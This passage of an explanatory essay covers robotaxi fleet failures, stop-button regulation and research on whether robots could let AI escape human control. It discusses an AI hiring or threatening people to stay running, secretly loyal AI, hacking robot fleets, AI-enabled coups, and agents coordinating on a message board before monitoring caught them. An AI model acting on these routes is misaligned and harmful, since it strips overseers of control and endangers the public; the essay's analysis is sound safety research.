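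If the article is right, each car followed a rule that sounds cautious, which was to stop after losing contact, and the combined result was dangerous. That rule may be reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but it is a bad rule for a fleet in which every car depends on the same connection and some are on a fast road.

China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months and resumed them in July, according to San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. A draft mandatory Chinese standard would require cars to use their onboard systems to handle a poor connection or a failure of remote assistance. This is a better solution than hiring more remote staff, who can't help a car that has lost its connection.

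Attackers could exploit the same shared connections. Common weaknesses include stolen staff credentials, passwords that many devices share, and software that accepts an update without checking who sent it. Someone who gained control of a company's update system might be able to send commands to its whole fleet, including a command to ignore later orders. Companies can limit the damage by requiring a digital signature on every update, sending it to a few robots first, and separating the emergency stop from the software that updates can change. The separate emergency stop matters most for stopping a robot, because it still works after the other measures have failed.

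### Are robots easier to stop than software agents?

Robots are easier to notice than software agents. OpenAI's agents used their message board for 11 days before the company's security monitoring raised an alert, while people in San Francisco were filming stalled robotaxis within hours. A robot also has to recharge, and it can't copy itself. If a company has 3,000 robotaxis, people have at most 3,000 machines to find, whereas a software agent with access to enough computers could start thousands of copies of itself.

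But a robot can injure someone before anybody has time to react. The cars that needed towing on 4 July showed that running out of power is also a poor substitute for a stop button. The battery may last for hours and then fail in a bad place.

Each robot in a fleet can cause physical harm, and a single error or intrusion can spread through the fleet almost as fast as it would through ordinary software.

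### What the law requires

The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Rules | Status | Duties that affect stopping or supervision |
|---|---|---|
| California's rules on autonomous vehicles | Adopted in April 2026; emergency provisions in force since 1 July | Answer first responders within 30 seconds, give them a manual override, and order cars out of emergency zones |
| UN rules on automated driving | Adopted in June 2026; countries must still apply them | Prove through a documented safety case that the system is safe |
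| US federal vehicle law | In force | Recall vehicles with safety defects |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed; government plans full implementation in the second half of 2027 | A licensed operator must deal with problems on trips without a driver |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Adopted in 2023; due to apply from 20 January 2027 | Fit emergency stops to most machines, and let a supervisor stop autonomous mobile machines remotely |

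California's rules respond most directly to the failures in San Francisco. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local officials can electronically close an emergency zone to autonomous vehicles. Companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. The rules also set qualifications and training for remote staff. Digital Policy Alert dates the emergency provisions to 1 July, three days before the fireworks jam. An order to leave can't free a car boxed in by traffic, and it may not reach the car if the mobile network is down.

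The California DMV, the state agency that issues the permits, can also restrict a fleet. On 11 November it barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, so the company's withdrawal from freeways that month was not entirely voluntary. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three of the cars had entered a closed construction area on US Route 101, and that another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over similar failures, so the agency stopped the freeway driving only after that repair had proved inadequate.

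The federal government does less in advance. It investigates defects and can require a recall. After the power cut, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, argued that the government should also regulate remote operations and require backup for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

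UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the UN rules as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that they come in two forms, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and a matching UN Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as No. 185. The United States takes part only in the treaty behind the Global Technical Regulation, and the rules would bind companies there only if it wrote them into its own law.

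Regulation number 185 seems more likely to enter into force in early 2027 than about a month after its adoption, which is when Autonomous Vehicle International expected it to. The treaty gives countries six months to object, and a formal notice from the United Nations (2026) confirms that they can object or choose not to apply the regulation.

The EU regulation covers many industrial and mobile robots, but not ordinary road vehicles, aircraft or weapons. It exempts machines from the emergency stop requirement if a stop would not reduce the risk. The manufacturer of a walking humanoid might try to use this exemption, although a controlled stop that lowers the robot first would usually be safer than no stop. Home robots are a harder case because many electrical household appliances fall under other safety laws instead. The rules for a laundry-folding humanoid's stop button may therefore depend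 on whether the robot counts as a household appliance.

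## Would an AI system need robots to stay beyond human control?

People can also stop an AI system by refusing to work for it. Even a system that had copied itself to computers its owners couldn't find would still need electricity that people generate and chips that people make. If those people all stopped working, the system would eventually stop too. Robots could remove this check by doing the work instead.

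### The physical work behind an AI system

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has proposed a test for when the check would be gone. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), she asks whether AI systems and their machines could survive and keep growing in number without any people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, her examples of the work this would require include maintaining power plants and mining quartz for chips. The table expands on her examples and gives rough timings, which would depend on local stocks and equipment.

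| Physical job | What would happen if nobody did it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Run power stations, deliver fuel and mend power lines | Data centres lose power once their backup runs out | Days to weeks |
| Maintain cooling and replace failed parts in data centres | Computers overheat or break down | Days to months |
| Transport parts and materials | Repairs and factories stop | Weeks |
| Mine and refine quartz, copper and other materials | Factories run out of supplies | Months |
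| Build and repair robots | The robots doing the other jobs wear out | Months to years |
| Make chips and the machines that make them | Nothing replaces worn-out chips | Years |

An AI system could run for a week on existing equipment, but it would need new chips to run for decades. Cotra's test is even stricter because it requires growth, so a system could fail it and still stay beyond human control for years.

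Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is plausible within 5–10 years, while Lee thinks it may never happen. They discuss tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use without writing it down. A technician may recognise a failing pump by its sound, which a robot couldn't learn from a manual. They also discuss profit. If one mechanic can cheaply look after an otherwise automatic mine, its owner has little reason to replace the mechanic. These points don't rule out self-sufficiency, but they suggest that the last few jobs could take much longer to automate than the rest. Five years also looks too soon, since forecasts put even a household robot with a few reliable skills in the early 2030s.

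### Could a system get people to do the work?

An AI system might not need robots if people kept working for it. The simplest way to get them to do so is to pay them. Waymo pays gig workers to close car doors, and they don't need to know anything about the car's software. A system with access to a bank account could similarly hire someone to replace a failed server. The worker might not need much skill either. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing her interview with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a very capable AI coaching unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone. But payment works best while nobody knows who the employer is, because investigators who discovered the system's account could freeze it.

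Often the system wouldn't have to deceive anyone, because the staff of a power station don't know which programs their electricity runs. Until OpenAI noticed what its agents were doing in July, the people who powered and cooled its computers had no reason to stop. Human labour is therefore a check on the system only if people learn that something is wrong, know which machines to stop supporting, and agree to do it.

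An AI system could use threats to keep people from shutting it down, but a threat would reveal the system and give many people a reason to act together against it. For example, a system that had broken into a hospital's computers could threaten to wipe the hospital's records unless staff kept the system running.

A system might also stay so useful that nobody wanted to withdraw support. Suppose switching it off would cost its owner $1 billion, and the owner sees a 1% chance that leaving it on will cause $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, so an owner who considered only money would leave it on, but would switch it off if the damage were certain. As more businesses came to depend on the system, switching it off would cost more, and the owner would accept a higher risk of damage to keep it running.

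Some terrible harms would not require a system to last long. Michael Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, a pandemic or gases that heat the planet. The Sociable reports that they concluded AI would have to do four things: aim to cause extinction, gain access to key physical systems, persuade or deceive people, and survive without human maintainers. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer wrote that he found this threat less tangible than pandemics and nuclear war in general. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, he wrote that the plan would fail without all four, but that people are developing these capabilities.

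But extinction is very hard to cause. In the pandemic scenario, an AI would have to keep running to reach isolated survivors. If it released a dangerous pathogen and lost power a week later, it would fail to cause extinction but could still kill millions of people.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI would not need to hurry, since it would have billions of years to carry out its plan once people had lost control. This assumes that people would not regain control. A system that relied on human maintainers would have to keep them cooperating the whole time, and they would have many chances to find out what they were maintaining.

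Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AI systems wouldn't have to be more intelligent than people to win a conflict, because they could outnumber people and control more resources. Many copies would help with hacking, planning and earning money. But copies running on a server can't repair a power line, so the number of robots matters more for physical work.

### How many robots are there?

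Factories had about 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. A robot workforce can grow only after replacing robots that wear out. Nearly 200,000 of the new robots must have been replacements, because the total grew by only about 400,000.

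Most factory robots are arms that repeat programmed movements in one place, and workers still far outnumber them. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every 66. Even South Korea, which has the highest ratio, has only one for every nine.

The federation has also begun counting humanoids, which come closer to a general replacement for human labour. Around 7,000 were sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. This is the best independent count, but it relies on suppliers and national industry associations, and leaves out military robots and home robots such as NEO. Many of the 7,000 did no productive work, because their buyers were research institutions or companies collecting training data.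 Carmakers were each testing a few dozen at most.

Bank of America expects much faster growth, with 90,000 humanoids shipped in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. If both are yearly figures, shipments would double about every 13 months.

### Ten doublings to a billion

Imagine that the world already had a million robots that could do most physical jobs. A billion of them would equal roughly a quarter of the human workforce. Growing from one to the other takes about ten doublings, because

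1,000,000 × 2¹⁰ = 1,024,000,000.

Ten doublings would take ten years at one doubling a year, and thirty years at one every three years. The number of industrial robots has taken almost seven years to double, and at that rate ten doublings would take nearly 70 years.

The initial number of robots matters less than how fast it doubles, because starting with 7,000 robots instead of a million adds only about seven doublings, or seven years at the fastest of these rates. But the humanoids sold so far can't do most physical jobs, so doubling their number would not bring a self-sufficient AI much closer.

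### Could robots build robots faster?

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue in *The industrial explosion* (2025) that the doubling time could become very short once robots build robots. A car factory can't make the workers it needs to expand, but a robot factory staffed by robots could. The new robots could build another factory, and the two factories could then build two more.

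Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen in three stages.

1. **AI directs human workers.** People supply the hands while AI supplies the skill and the planning. Davidson and Hadshar think this could multiply physical output by ten within a few years.
2. **Robots replace the workers.** With present physical technology, they estimate that robots and the factories behind them could double about once a year, and then faster as the designs improve.
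3. **Machines build things atom by atom.** This technology doesn't exist yet. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss a case for doubling times of a week, which would fit ten doublings into ten weeks.

How fast robots could multiply depends on how much work each one does and how much work it takes to build another. Suppose a robot works 8,000 hours a year, and building another takes 8,000 hours of work, including its share of new mines, factories and power stations. Each robot can then build one copy of itself a year, so the number of robots doubles every year. If better designs cut the work to 2,000 hours, the number doubles every three months.

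If people still had to do 5% of the original work, or 400 hours per robot, a million people working 2,000 hours a year could supply enough labour for 5 million robots a year, however many robots already existed. Production would stop doubling, and building a billion robots would take 200 years. Hiring 100 times as many people would cut that to two years, but production still couldn't keep doubling unless the number of people did too. Explosive growth therefore depends on automating nearly every job in the chain, including the awkward ones that Cotra and Lee disagree about.

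Materials could also be a limit, with shortages more likely in specialised parts, such as strong magnets, precision bearings and chips, than in bulk metal. A billion robots of 60 kg each would weigh 60 million tonnes, about 3% of the weight of steel the world makes in a year. Energy is another possible limit. If each robot used 300 watts on average, a billion would use just under a tenth of the world's electricity, and building and running the mines and factories needed to make them would take far more.

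Those factories also depend on one another. If robot factories could double every year but bearing factories only every five years, robot production would soon slow to the pace of bearing production. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that nearly all the parts of the company's Optimus humanoid are new and have no supply chain yet, according to the Bulgarian news site Taralej. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's post proposed avoiding worldwide supply chains by growing biological robots from tiny creatures like fruit flies, which can double their total mass every one to three days, but nobody knows how to do this.

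*Toward deep automation* criticises the idea that humanoids will simply replace factory workers, because manufacturing depends on an enormously complex infrastructure that few people see. It still predicts that AI and robotics will transform production. If this is right, specialised machines could do much of the work, and the number of humanoids would be a poor measure of how close the world was to self-sufficient AI.

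Robots also have to last. If each robot builds one copy of itself a year but half of all robots break down beyond repair in that year, the total grows by 50% instead of 100%, and doubling takes about 20 months. Breakdowns that need a human mechanic are worse, because human working hours then limit growth again.

Davidson and Hadshar make a good case that full automation would let industry grow much faster than it does now. Their estimate that it would double every year is less certain, because the slowest part of the production chain limits growth and nobody has automated a whole chain. Mines and power stations often take years to plan and build even when money is plentiful. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian states might have an advantage here, perhaps because they can more easily override local objections.

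People would notice the new mines and factories needed for such growth long before robots numbered a billion, and could stop the expansion while it still needed their labour. But companies and governments might be driving it, for profit or military strength, and would then have little wish to stop it. In another post, Ajeya Cotra describes a point well beyond bare self-sufficiency at which every country relies on a fully automated military. AI systems could then easily take over the world if they wanted to.

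### Soldiers who can't refuse

Robot armies would be dangerous even if every robot obeyed its commander. Throughout history, rulers have needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people have sometimes refused. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could remove the need for their cooperation and allow a small group, or even one person, to seize a country.

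Suppose a coup needs 20 officers, and each is 90% likely to go along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 do is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If one AI system commands the same forces, the plotter needs only that system to obey. Real officers don't decide independently, since each tries to guess what the others will do. That can help a coup once it seems certain to succeed, but in stable democracies it usually hinders one, because soldiers expect one another to stay loyal.

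Forethought describes four ways of using military AI for a coup:

- **Orders from the top.** The military's robots put a leader's commands above the law, perhaps because a government introduced them in a hurry during a crisis.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company has its systems trained to serve that person covertly, and those systems help to design the military's robots.
- **Hacking.** Someone with far better hacking tools than anyone else disables some of the robots and takes control of others.
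- **A hidden army.** A group that is far ahead in AI designs and builds its own weapons without human workers who might report it.

None of these plans needs a billion robots. Some of the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 took only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening, so a few thousand capable robots might be enough.

The argument assumes AI much better than today's, able to surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design and hacking. The first three routes also assume that armies have widely adopted robots that can fully replace soldiers. Today's drones are far from that, since even a small one usually needs a crew, and any crew member could refuse orders.

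One objection is that armies will be careful about weapons that could overthrow their own governments. Forethought agrees but expects competition between countries to weaken that caution. Another objection is that nobody could hack enough different systems at once. Forethought answers that many might share the same flaw if one company's AI designed them all. This is plausible, since a single mistake in Waymo's software can already affect thousands of cars, but armies could reduce the danger by buying from several suppliers.

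A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* raises a different problem. The plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check. If the AI had other aims, it could take power for itself. Forethought also allows for this possibility, which means that robot forces under one person's command make both a human coup and an AI takeover easier.

Human mechanics might remain even after robots had replaced human soldiers, and they could refuse to charge or repair the robots. Their refusal would be a real check on a long occupation but a weak one on a coup, which may be over within a day.

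Forethought recommends training military AI to refuse illegal orders, and dividing control so that no one person can direct enough robots to stage a coup. It admits that refusal is hard to specify, because in a constitutional crisis different authorities may disagree about the law. Armies also want weapons that respect the chain of command, as the 2026 US memorandum on military AI emphasises. Dividing control seems more dependable, because it doesn't require software to settle a constitutional dispute. But a popular leader could demand that the military end the division, so it has to be in place before anyone wants to abuse control of the robots.

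### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without anybody seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because they need human work. People influence these systems by voting and choosing what to buy, but also by being necessary to them. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, whatever its leaders think of them.

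If AI did most of the work, companies would have less reason to make what people want, because most people would have much less to spend without wages. Wages have accounted for around 60% of the US economy for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Companies that kept people in charge of decisions would lose business to faster rivals, much as Gwern argued that AI tools would lose out to agents. The successful companies could then use their profits to influence governments and public opinion, which would make the process harder to reverse.

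Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Workers who earn $60 in a $100 economy become relatively disempowered if AI expands the economy to $1,000 while their wages stay at $60. They can buy as much as before, but their share has fallen from 60% to 6% and they have far less influence over what the economy produces. Their disempowerment becomes absolute if AI companies then bid up the price of land and energy until $60 no longer covers food and housing.

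Robots affect how much bargaining power people could lose to AI. People would probably keep it longest in physical work, because software can take over office work first. A builder who follows an AI's instructions no longer decides what to build, but can still go on strike. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour with mass production. If a robot at that price could also do the builder's job, few people could live on a wage low enough to compete.

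This route doesn't require any AI system to resist shutdown or want power. Each could do exactly what its owner asked, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual systems is not enough. But it assumes that AI can replace people in nearly all useful work, that anyone who holds back loses out to competitors, and that governments fail to coordinate in time.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. The criticism has some force, because mass unemployment could lead to strikes, new laws or political upheaval, any of which might slow the building of data centres and robots while both still needed human labour. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate resistance but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to weaken it. Whether that would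 work probably depends on how quickly people lost their jobs, since it is easier to organise against a sudden shock than a slow decline.

The link between taxes and democracy is also weaker than the argument suggests. Forethought compares AI profits to oil revenues, which often make governments less accountable because they don't need to tax their citizens. But Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, has remained a democracy with large oil revenues. This is a reason to share out AI wealth and protect elections before human labour loses its value.

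Labour's share of the US economy remained stable through earlier waves of automation, so they didn't produce the decline that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left the rest to people, whereas AI might take over those too. A long fall in labour's share would be an early sign that they were right, although people could still vote to redistribute the income.
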